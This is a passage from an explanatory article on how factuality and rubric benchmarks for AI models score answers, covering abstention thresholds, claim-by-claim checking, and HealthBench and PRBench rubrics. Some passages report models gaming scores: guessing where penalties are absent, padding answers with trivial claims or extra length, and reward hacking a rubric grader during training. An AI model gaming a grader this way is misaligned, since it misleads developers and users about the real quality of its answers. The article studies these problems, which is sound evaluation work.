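
Answering pays only if this is greater than 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides with a minus sign, so it cancels and leaves

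p > t

A model should therefore answer only when its probability of being right exceeds the threshold t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so one mistake cancels one right answer. At t = 0.75 it loses 3 points, and at t = 0.9 it loses 9. (The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At t = 0 there is no penalty, so the rule is the same as plain accuracy.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong date in a pub quiz, so a hospital might want t = 0.9 or higher. Kalai and colleagues accept that a general test can't reflect the harm in each case. They want tests to state the threshold so that a model can adapt to it, as students once did when American university entrance tests deducted marks for wrong answers. If the threshold is hidden, one model may beat another on some tests and lose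 to it on others simply because they guess at different rates.

### One set of answers, four scores

SimpleQA already gives some credit for abstention through its F-score. This combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts. It uses the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n abstentions,

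F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Abstaining on a question adds 1 to the F-score's denominator, while answering adds 2, so a wrong answer lowers the score more than an abstention does. Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score still rewards any guess with at least a 50% chance of being right, but it often rewards much weaker guesses too. An answer with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average, so guessing gives a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is greater than half the F-score the model would have after abstaining. If that F-score is 0.30, the model gains from a guess that has only a 16% chance of being right.

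*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler score. Its test, from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The Omniscience Index is the percentage of all questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. Apart from its scale, which runs from −100 to 100, this is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5.

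These scores can rank two models differently. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong and abstains on 35.

| Score | Model A | Model B | When a guess pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% | Always |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.67 | Above half the F-score |
| Omniscience Index | 20 | 45 | Above 50% confidence |
| Total points at t = 0.75 | −60 | 25 | Above 75% confidence |

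At t = 0.75, model A loses 120 points for its 40 wrong answers, twice the 60 it gets for its right ones. Model B gets 55 points for its right answers and loses 30 for its 10 wrong ones. Model A leads only on plain accuracy. It has 5 more right answers than model B but also 30 more wrong ones, so model B is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than one sixth as much harm as a right one does good.

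Real models show similar reversals. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's older model o3 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5 (57% against 56%), but GPT-5 abstained more often and had the higher F-score (59.7 against 57.6).

The F-score can also make very different models look alike. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2. Claude attempted about a third of the questions and answered 16% of all the questions wrong. Gemini attempted almost all of them and answered 69% wrong. Under the rule with t = 0.5, Claude would score about 3 and Gemini about −41.

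When Jackson and colleagues published their index in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% incorrectly, for a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but came first, with a score of 4.8, because it made far fewer mistakes. Even Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% right and about 22% wrong, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

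A model that refused every question would be useless, yet it would score 0 on the index and would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues note that no real model came close, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. But a buyer should still look at accuracy alongside the index.

What counts as an abstention isn't always clear, either. A model asked to name Barack Obama's children might list three possible pairs of names, including the right one, and say it isn't sure. The instructions for OpenAI's original grader treat such a reply as wrong, while those for SimpleQA Verified treat it as an abstention. If wrong answers carry a heavy penalty, that difference could decide which of two models ranks higher.

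### What short questions leave out

In tests like SimpleQA, only the answer to the question counts toward the score. One question asked who was governor of Assam from February to May 1949. A model correctly named Sri Prakasa, but added that he had served until May 1950, which conflicts with the dates in the question. The original grader marked replies like this inconsistently. Haas and colleagues told their grader to ignore such additions, so a reply can earn full marks even if the rest of it contains mistakes. This makes marking more consistent, but a user who copied the whole reply into an essay would copy the mistakes too.

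Wei and colleagues say it is unknown whether models that do well on short questions also get more statements right in long answers, which may contain dozens of them. A model that has learnt to abstain when asked for a single date might still include a doubtful date in a biography, where leaving it out would make the text look incomplete.

The rules that make short questions easy to mark also exclude most ordinary requests. Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions, and SimpleQA accepts only questions with one indisputable answer. Either rule would exclude most of the PRISM conversations described earlier. A question about the notice period in a rental contract could have a reference answer if the test included the contract. But if a tenant asked for a letter to the landlord, two people working independently would write different letters, so OpenAI's procedure would discard the question.

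## How is a long answer checked claim by claim?

Researchers check long answers by splitting them into atomic claims, which a checker can judge one at a time. This works even for text that can't have a reference answer, such as a letter to a landlord. The letter may state the notice period, the tenancy's start date and the deposit amount, and each of those statements is true or false.

### One paragraph, step by step

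Suppose a user asks about a bridge and a model writes this invented reply:

The engineer Ada Finch designed Marrowby Bridge, which opened in 1931 and carries cars and trains. A storm closed it for a month in 1987.

The checker first splits each sentence into claims. In an answer about Marrowby Bridge, "It carries cars and trains" becomes two claims, because one could be true without the other. The checker then drops anything no source could settle, such as the opinion that the bridge is lovely or the statement that it plays "an important role", which is too vague to test. It rewrites the remaining claims so that each makes sense alone, changing "it opened in 1931" to "Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931". Finally, the checker looks for evidence and labels each claim.

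| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Finch was an engineer | Her obituary confirms it | Supported |
| Ada Finch designed Marrowby Bridge | A local history confirms it | Supported |
| Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931 | A newspaper reported the opening in 1932 | Contradicted |
| Marrowby Bridge carries cars | A current road map confirms it | Supported |
| Marrowby Bridge carries trains | The railway closed in 1964 | Contradicted |
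| A storm closed Marrowby Bridge for a month in 1987 | None found | Inconclusive |

Three of the six claims have support, so the paragraph scores 50%. If the checker left out the inconclusive claim, the score would be 60%. If somebody later found a record of the storm in a local archive, the score would be 67%. The score depends on the evidence the checker can find as well as on what the model wrote.

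### FActScore and the share of supported claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored each answer by the share of its atomic claims that a chosen source supports, then averaged these scores over all the answers in which the model didn't abstain. They tested the method on biographies, using Wikipedia as the source. Biographies consist mostly of specific facts, and Wikipedia rarely contradicts itself about them. The score gives every claim equal weight, regardless of its importance.

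Researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted the list of claims for each biography, freelancers corrected the list, and other freelancers looked up the claims. A typical biography contained 26 to 41 claims, and the work cost about $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two freelancers worked separately, and they agreed 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the system.

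Claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than claims near the beginning, which matters for any test based on short questions, even though the systems are long out of date. Min and colleagues suggest that models usually start with well-known facts, such as a person's nationality, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims by Perplexity's search-based system that the freelancers had marked as unsupported. Five were subjective, three were the freelancers' own mistakes, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent. Another seven were marked as unsupported only because Wikipedia didn't mention them, on the assumption that it would have if they were true. One was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which he could easily have done without Wikipedia recording it.

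Checking the 6,500 biographies in a second experiment by hand would have cost $26,000, at $4 each, so Min and colleagues automated the work. Their program used a language model to read relevant Wikipedia passages and judge each claim. They report an error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, not the share of claims the program mislabelled, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Even random labels, which give a score of 50%, came within 7.5 points of the human score for one system. The 2% also depends on choosing the best version of the program for each system. The version that was 0.4 points off for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity.

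### Why precision alone favours saying little

FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Suppose one answer makes four claims, all true, and another makes 20, of which 18 are true. The short answer scores higher, 100% to 90%. But many readers would prefer the long one because it gives them 14 more true facts, even with its two errors.

SAFE, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, follows FActScore's procedure but searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It adds steps to rewrite vague claims and drop irrelevant ones. It also measures recall, or how much of the desirable information an answer contains. SAFE came with LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4 that ask for detailed answers on 38 topics.

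Measuring recall properly would require a list of every fact that an ideal answer should include. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, SAFE's creators considered such a list impossible in most cases. They instead chose a number K, the number of supported facts that a user would want. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

precision P = S / (S + N)

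recall R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is a harmonic mean, like SimpleQA's F-score. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The table shows how K affects the two answers' scores.

| | Short answer (4 of 4 true) | Long answer (18 of 20 true) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 90% |
| F1@K with K = 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| F1@K with K = 11 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| F1@K with K = 32 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

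The short answer scores higher only if K is 4 or less. K should therefore reflect how much the user wants to know, but researchers often base it on how much models write. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, which was 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations and 32 for LongFact. Adding wordy models to the comparison could therefore raise K and lower a concise model's score, even if its answers stayed the same.

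Short answers can lower a model's score. In tests by Song and colleagues, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16.0 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while another averaged 8.6 and scored 43.5. The researchers attribute the lower score to the shorter answers.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K "semi-arbitrary" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. It also checks whether answers are helpful, since a model could otherwise add true facts nobody asked for. Min and colleagues similarly recommend publishing the average number of claims and the abstention rate alongside precision. Separate figures make models harder to rank, but they let a buyer decide how many more errors to accept in exchange for more detail.

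### VeriScore and claims worth checking

Song and colleagues developed VeriScore because FActScore and SAFE try to check everything. SAFE extracted the claim that 3.2 is a number, for example. From a text about Longwood House, it extracted the claims that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, so are the other three, and the model gets credit four times.

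VeriScore extracts only claims about a specific event or state, and keeps details such as the time and place attached. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" remains one claim, and it fails if any part is wrong. The extracting model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "it" or "she" with a name as it extracts each claim. SAFE does this afterwards, in the first of two extra steps that together cost at least $1.70 per 100 claims. The second step sometimes removed claims that were worth checking.

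Three annotators compared lists of claims from both methods and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements. Song and colleagues had told them to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. The result shows that VeriScore extracts claims as intended, but doesn't show whether its final scores are more accurate.

Song and colleagues tested whether people could agree on the labels by giving three annotators the same 50 claims and search results. All three agreed on 82% of the claims, and two of the three agreed on another 14%. Each claim received the majority's label, and claims without a majority counted as inconclusive.

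Of the 320 claims the annotators labelled, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported. In this sample, 94% of the unsupported claims were undecided, so a precision of 55% doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false.

Automatic checking can also be expensive. Running VeriScore with OpenAI's models on 400 answers cost $1,038, or about $2.60 per answer, compared with $4 for a human check of a short biography. Song and colleagues also trained smaller open models that avoid these fees, but extracting the claims from 400 answers with them took about four hours on one graphics processor. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version of VeriScore.

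Researchers still use VeriScore, though with newer checkers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5. A better checker may find evidence that an older one missed, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

### FACTS Grounding and supplied documents

Checkers don't need to search the web if the user has supplied the source. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,719 requests, each with a document such as a financial report or a medical study. They instructed the models to use only that document.

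Several model graders check whether the source document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer, so an answer with 18 of 20 claims supported gets the same result as one with none. This strictness suits answers about a rental contract, where one invented clause could cost the tenant money. But the test only measures whether an answer is faithful to its source, so a false answer can pass if the source is wrong.

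Such a strict rule further rewards answers that say little. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a model could reply that the company "faced challenges". The document supports that answer, but it doesn't explain the drop. The graders therefore also check whether the answer fulfils the request. In the first version, an answer failed this check only if all three graders rejected it. The check lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and swapped the ranks of the top two models.

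Jacovi and colleagues compared the graders' verdicts with human labels on 402 answers. The three graders they chose accepted 32%, 45% and 56% of the answers that people had judged inaccurate. For the second version, Cheng and colleagues switched to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on 320 other answers. Their published figures imply that GPT-5 accepted 22 of the 68 inaccurate answers and Gemini accepted 35. GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 accurate ones. A checker can therefore miss many errors even when it has a clear definition and the complete source.

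In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the second version with 74.2%, ahead of GPT-5 with 69.6% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. The graders are so unreliable that differences of a few points are weak evidence of which model is most faithful to its sources.

### Checks on prompts like those of real users

People ask about much more than biographies and supplied documents, so AI companies can also test their models on prompts that resemble their users' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes a grader with web access that looked for minor and major factual errors in answers to such prompts.

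People independently judged the claims the grader had extracted, and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, given how many errors Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed. But OpenAI doesn't report in how many disagreements the grader was right, or whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's.

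OpenAI reported error rates for both individual claims and whole answers. The share of claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for its predecessor, o3, and the share of answers with a major error was 78% lower. For the faster version, compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. The rate for whole answers is closer to what a user experiences. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

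OpenAI also used o3 to check answers to the LongFact and FActScore prompts. The model listed the relevant claims in each answer, looked them up on the web in batches of ten, and marked each one true, false or unsure. Human Progress, quoting *Nature*, gives some of the results for questions about people and places.

| Model | Claims with errors, with web access | Claims with errors, without it |
|---|---|---|
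| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 1.1% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the three, had the lowest error rate without web access. It may have learned more facts, or made fewer and safer claims. We can't tell which from an error rate, for the same reason that precision is higher for the answer with four claims.

Figures from different reports are also hard to combine into a trend. Weights & Biases, a software company, gives an error rate of 4.8% for GPT-5's reasoning version on ChatGPT prompts. AIgazine, citing OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.2, says 7.3% of answers from GPT-5's reasoning version contained a major error. If both second-hand figures are right, and both count answers with major errors, OpenAI probably changed the prompts or the grader between reports. A newer model's error rate is therefore comparable with an older model's only when both come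 from the same report.

OpenAI later added a test on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on these conversations. This kind of test favours the new model because the conversations were selected for an earlier model's mistakes, some of which happened by chance and might not recur even if the same model answered again. The test also omits conversations in which users didn't notice any errors.

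The approach continued in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026), which has separate sections on hallucinations (false statements by a model) and on cases flagged by users. On 29 October, OpenAI updated Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated model had a higher factual error rate than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though a lower one than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Reducing flattery and length evidently doesn't guarantee better accuracy. OpenAI charted the error rates without giving exact figures.

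OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a result that made its new version look worse. But all these results are self-reported. OpenAI chooses the prompts, the grader and the models it compares, and outsiders can't repeat a test on private conversations. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called that model's system card thin. He noted that a check on realistic traffic had found more overconfident answers than before. OpenAI suspected that the grader was wrongly flagging answers but had not yet investigated, and he argued for assuming the worst until it did.

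### Missing evidence

The accuracy of claim-by-claim checks depends on the evidence they find. Song and colleagues searched extensively for evidence on a claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868, and found nothing that supported or contradicted it. VeriScore would count the claim as an error even if it were true. A check can also count a false statistic as correct when many websites repeat it.

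A checker can at least report undecided claims separately, as OpenAI did with its "unsure" label. The bridge paragraph would then have three supported claims, two contradicted ones and one unknown, and a person could spend ten minutes checking the unknown one in the archive. A separate label wouldn't help with false claims that many websites repeat, because the checker would have no reason to use it.

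### Trivial claims and omissions

Counting every claim equally lets trivial truths offset serious errors. If the model added six statements such as "Marrowby Bridge is a bridge" to its paragraph, precision would rise from 50% to 75% (9 of 12), although the reader would have learned nothing new. VeriScore excludes some of this padding, but it would still give a claim about the colour of the railings as much weight as a warning that the bridge is unsafe.

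An accurate answer can also leave out what matters most. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. It mentions that she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it and became queen. F1@K doesn't solve this problem, because K is only a number of facts and doesn't specify which ones.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes building a list of facts from documents retrieved for each question and measuring how many of the important ones the answer covers. This would penalise the biography for the missing fact if the documents mentioned it.

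Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts, and some non-essential ones, for each image question in the FACTS tests. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing on the list, in the image or in common knowledge. One question asked models to identify a locomotive and say when it was introduced. One model identified it but gave the wrong year, so its answer covered one of the two essential facts and contradicted the other.

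Reporting coverage and contradictions separately also shows how models differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the coverage check in 67.7% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. GPT-5 passed the coverage check less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%). The share of answers that did both was nearly the same, at 46.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44.1% for GPT-5. The method is laborious because someone has to decide in advance what matters for every question.

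### True claims that mislead, and reasoning nobody can look up

Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide what they imply together. Suppose a model writes that the council replaced the cables of Marrowby Bridge in March and that the bridge closed in April. Both statements could be true, but together they suggest that the repair went wrong, when a flood caused the closure. A checker that looks up each statement separately would give the answer full marks. Min and colleagues warn that their method may not suit text that misleads by implication.

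Sometimes a claim asserts that two facts are connected. Song and colleagues discuss the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether the victory strengthened the reputation. VeriScore avoids this problem by keeping the sentence whole, but longer claims are harder to verify. Claims from answers to everyday "explain it simply" questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographies, and were more likely to combine several ideas that no single web page connects.

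A FACTS-style list can help with omissions, and a checker that reads the whole answer might notice a misleading implication. Conclusions drawn from many facts are harder to check. Another of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing world. To judge it, a checker would have to choose economic measures, compare several countries over time and decide how much of an advantage counts as an edge. Two economists could agree on every figure and still label the claim differently.

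## How can an answer be marked when there is no single right one?

Some questions have several good answers, such as a patient's question about stopping a medicine or a company's question about how to structure a merger. Nobody can write a single reference answer for such a question, but experts can often list what a good answer should contain and what it must not say. A list like this, written for one question with points for each criterion, is called a rubric. In GDPval, professionals choose between two finished pieces of work, but a grader with a rubric only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion.

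### How HealthBench works

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It has 5,000 health conversations, and the model must answer the last message in each. HLTH (2025) reports that OpenAI built the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who covered 26 medical specialties and 49 languages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some of the conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty.

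The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in all. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and following instructions. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

A criterion can carry positive points for something desirable or negative points for something harmful. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a test for law and finance that follows HealthBench's method, give the formula:

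score = points of all the criteria the answer meets / total points of the positive criteria

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks what to take for a headache. Combining warfarin with ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding. A physician might write the rubric below. Answer A recommends paracetamol in a single sentence. Answer B recommends paracetamol, explains why and includes the emergency warning, but adds that occasional ibuprofen is safe. Answer C only says that ibuprofen is safe.

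| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol as the first choice | +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Says to get emergency help if the headache is sudden and severe or follows a blow to the head | +6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Explains the advice in plain language | +4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | −10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Score (total out of 20) | | 50% | 50% | −50% |

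A single answer can score below zero. A model's overall score is the average of its answers' scores, or zero if that average is negative. The average here is 17%. Resetting C's score to zero before averaging would give 33%, and C's dangerous advice would then lower the average no more than a blank reply would.

A and B get the same score, although only B could put the user in hospital. A penalty of 20 points would lower B to 0%, but a physician would have to decide how many points of good advice a possible haemorrhage should cancel. PRBench limits each criterion to 10 points, positive or negative.

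### How often physicians agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same answer by the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

That leaves 77.5% agreement. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). The physicians' agreement was therefore only a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

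Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The choice of criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the particular case for most of the rest. The physicians disagreed most often about whether a model should have asked for more information (30.0%). The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers could therefore reduce disagreement slightly by supplying the missing details.

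These figures cover only 34 criteria that OpenAI used across many conversations. Most of these criteria require physicians to judge what a good answer should be like rather than check a specific fact, so physicians may agree more often on factual criteria, such as the one about paracetamol.

OpenAI reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, and agreement in the same range between physicians and GPT-4.1. Borgohain and Mariathas's figure is slightly higher, presumably because OpenAI measured agreement differently. GPT-4.1's score, averaged over criteria met and criteria not met, was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match with the physicians.

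### Scores since 2025

When HealthBench came out, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than physicians did with their written answers, The Decoder reports. That doesn't prove the models gave better medical advice, because a doctor who replies in three sentences will miss many of the points in a long rubric, including some that the patient doesn't need.

OpenAI published a harder successor, *HealthBench Professional*, in 2026. It uses conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, paperwork and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric, and OpenAI chose examples that were difficult for its current models.

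Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*, a third-party list from May 2026, gives scores of 46.2 for GPT-5, 47 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 48.1 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's general models therefore gained only about two points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59. In Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*, answers written by physicians scored 43.7, and the highest entry, a medical system called MDIA, scored 62.7. These scores can't be compared with those on the original HealthBench, where o3 got about 60%, because the questions and the grader are different.

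### Rubrics for law, finance and research

PRBench, from the data company Scale AI, has 1,100 questions on law and finance, with 10 to 30 criteria each and 19,356 in total. The 182 authors included lawyers and finance professionals with a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the questions on their own work or on what clients ask them.

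A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and an automatic check looked for criteria that were vague or combined several points. Independent experts then approved 93.9% of the finished criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. On 101 questions, two experts marked the same answers. Their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model grader agreed with them about as well (0.60). The experts agreed with each other more than the physicians did on HealthBench's shared criteria, perhaps because Scale AI required criteria that most readers would apply in the same way.

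In November 2025, the best scores were 51% in finance and 50% in law. On the hardest half of the questions, they were 39% and 37%. Scale Labs now ranks Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 first in both fields, with 59.5% in finance and 61.6% in law, so even the leading model misses a large part of what the experts wanted.

*ProfBench* (2025) covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, with 20 tasks in each field for people with a doctorate or an MBA. People judged 7,347 times whether a particular answer met a particular criterion, and developers can use these verdicts to test model graders. Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ProfBench* that GPT-5 did best, with 65.9%.

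In *ResearchRubrics*, Manasi Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Even leading agents, including Google's and OpenAI's, met less than 68% of the rubric's criteria on average. They mostly lost points by missing requirements that the user had implied but not stated, and by reasoning poorly about what they had found. Building the test took more than 2,800 hours for about 2,500 criteria, more than an hour each. Test makers can reuse a rubric, but not a vote, for every new model. Still, the time this takes helps explain why such tests are small.

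### Errors that nobody listed

A rubric can also miss errors that its criteria don't cover. If answer A about warfarin had recommended ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, its score would still be 50%, because the rubric has no criterion about the dose.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had o3 answer medical questions and another model insert one error into each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 kinds, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a drug the patient shouldn't take. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers and concluded in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Farrow and colleagues then marked the original and altered answers with the same rubric.

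| Test | Original scored higher | Same score | Answer with the error scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The last column is probably partly due to graders judging the same sentence differently on two occasions. If these inconsistencies favour each answer equally often, they also explain some of the original answers' wins. In that case, only about 20% of the errors on HealthBench actually lowered the score (31.1 − 11.2).

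HealthBench's criteria worked best for errors that a physician would expect. When the altered answer told someone who needed urgent care to wait, the original scored higher in 72.8% of pairs. When the altered answer gave a wrong dose, the original scored higher in only 19.9%, even though the reviewers largely agreed that such errors could change a patient's treatment. A physician can foresee that a model might fail to send someone to hospital, but can't list every wrong number it might give. The number of criteria probably also matters, since HealthBench Professional has about two per question and HealthBench about eleven.

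Planted errors may differ from those that models make on their own, and nobody checked that o3's original answers had no errors. But the clinicians' reviews suggest that the ties were not harmless.

Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added a criterion for each kind of error, which caught 90.6% of the invented evidence and 61.8% of the wrong treatments in a sample. But the grader also often labelled real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training. They then used a simplified version of SAFE to check answers claim by claim on the web, in 380 pairs with tied scores. This flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and it would take a further check to know how many of those flags were false.

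### Taste, length and training to the list

Even a carefully written rubric reflects its author's preferences. One PRBench question asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. An answer earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical warning signs and 7 for naming at least two tactics for timing payments. An equally competent banker might have asked for two warning signs, or preferred one that was well explained. The 93.9% approval rate only partly resolves this problem, because approving someone else's criterion is easier than arriving at it independently, and two experts working separately would be unlikely to write the same list. Still, anyone can read a published criterion and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated reasons behind a vote.

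Rubrics can also reward length. If an extra paragraph has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion worth 5 points and a 2% chance of triggering a 10-point penalty, adding it gains the model 0.8 points on average (0.2 × 5 − 0.02 × 10), whether or not the user wants to read it. But longer answers don't always score higher. Three of the models tested on PRBench wrote answers nearly twice as long as those of the best models but scored lower, and Kimi K2 Thinking matched two of those three in finance with much shorter answers. LLM Reference, a site that compares models, treats the length-adjusted score as the standard one for HealthBench Professional. Like style control, this adjustment can penalise useful detail.

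Developers increasingly use rubric scores as rewards in training, which encourages models to satisfy only the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The scores it gave rose sharply, while those from a separate panel of graders rose much less and then levelled off. Part of the apparent progress came from points that GPT-4o-mini had awarded by mistake. A better grader would make fewer such mistakes, but it would still apply the same rubric. Farrow and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and others in which training on rubrics made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

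### Do the totals match experts' overall judgement?

Experts can approve every criterion and agree on which ones each answer meets, yet still think the answer with the lower total is better. The agreement figures for HealthBench and PRBench don't rule this out, because they measure agreement on individual criteria.

*RubricBench* (2026) comes closer to testing the totals. It gave model graders pairs of answers and compared their choices with human preferences. The graders matched those preferences more often with rubrics written by people than with rubrics they had written themselves, so human criteria help predict which answer people will prefer, though not necessarily which one is correct.

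The planted errors give more direct evidence about correctness, and that evidence weakens the case for using total scores to measure it. The clinicians thought most of the errors they reviewed mattered, but most pairs of answers on HealthBench received the same score.

### Separating accuracy from completeness and tone

Only some grading criteria measure correctness. In PRBench, the categories for legal accuracy, applying the law to the facts, correct procedure and financial accuracy mostly measure it. Others reward practical advice, extra insight or following instructions. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that in ResearchQA, a test with 21,400 research questions, the share of criteria met measures how complete an answer is rather than how correct it is.

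Farrow and colleagues tested how much the factual criteria contribute. They took 195 medical questions, each with one correct answer and one convincing wrong one, and generated detailed rubrics for them. About 79% of the criteria concerned a specific fact that a grader could look up. With the full rubrics, the correct answer scored higher in 77.4% of pairs and tied in 3.6%. Without the factual criteria, it scored higher in only 46.7% and tied in 39%. The conditions were favourable because the model that wrote the rubrics was given most of the research summary that the correct answer came from.

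With a general rubric used for every question, the convincing wrong answers scored higher than the correct ones on qualities such as relevance and completeness. Adding those marks to the accuracy marks can therefore cancel out the penalty for being wrong.

Separate scores need a different formula, since a category that contains only penalties has no positive points to divide by. Akyürek and colleagues measure where an answer's total falls between the lowest and highest possible for the category. In the warfarin example, the two criteria about painkillers measure accuracy, and their total can range from −10 to 10. Answer A has 10 points and scores 100%, while Answer B has 0 and scores 50%, so they no longer tie. Answer B still gets full marks for the emergency warning and the plain explanation. But a blank reply would also score 50% for accuracy, because it neither gains nor loses points,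 so a buyer also needs to know how often each model made one of the listed false statements.

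## Can a language model do the marking?

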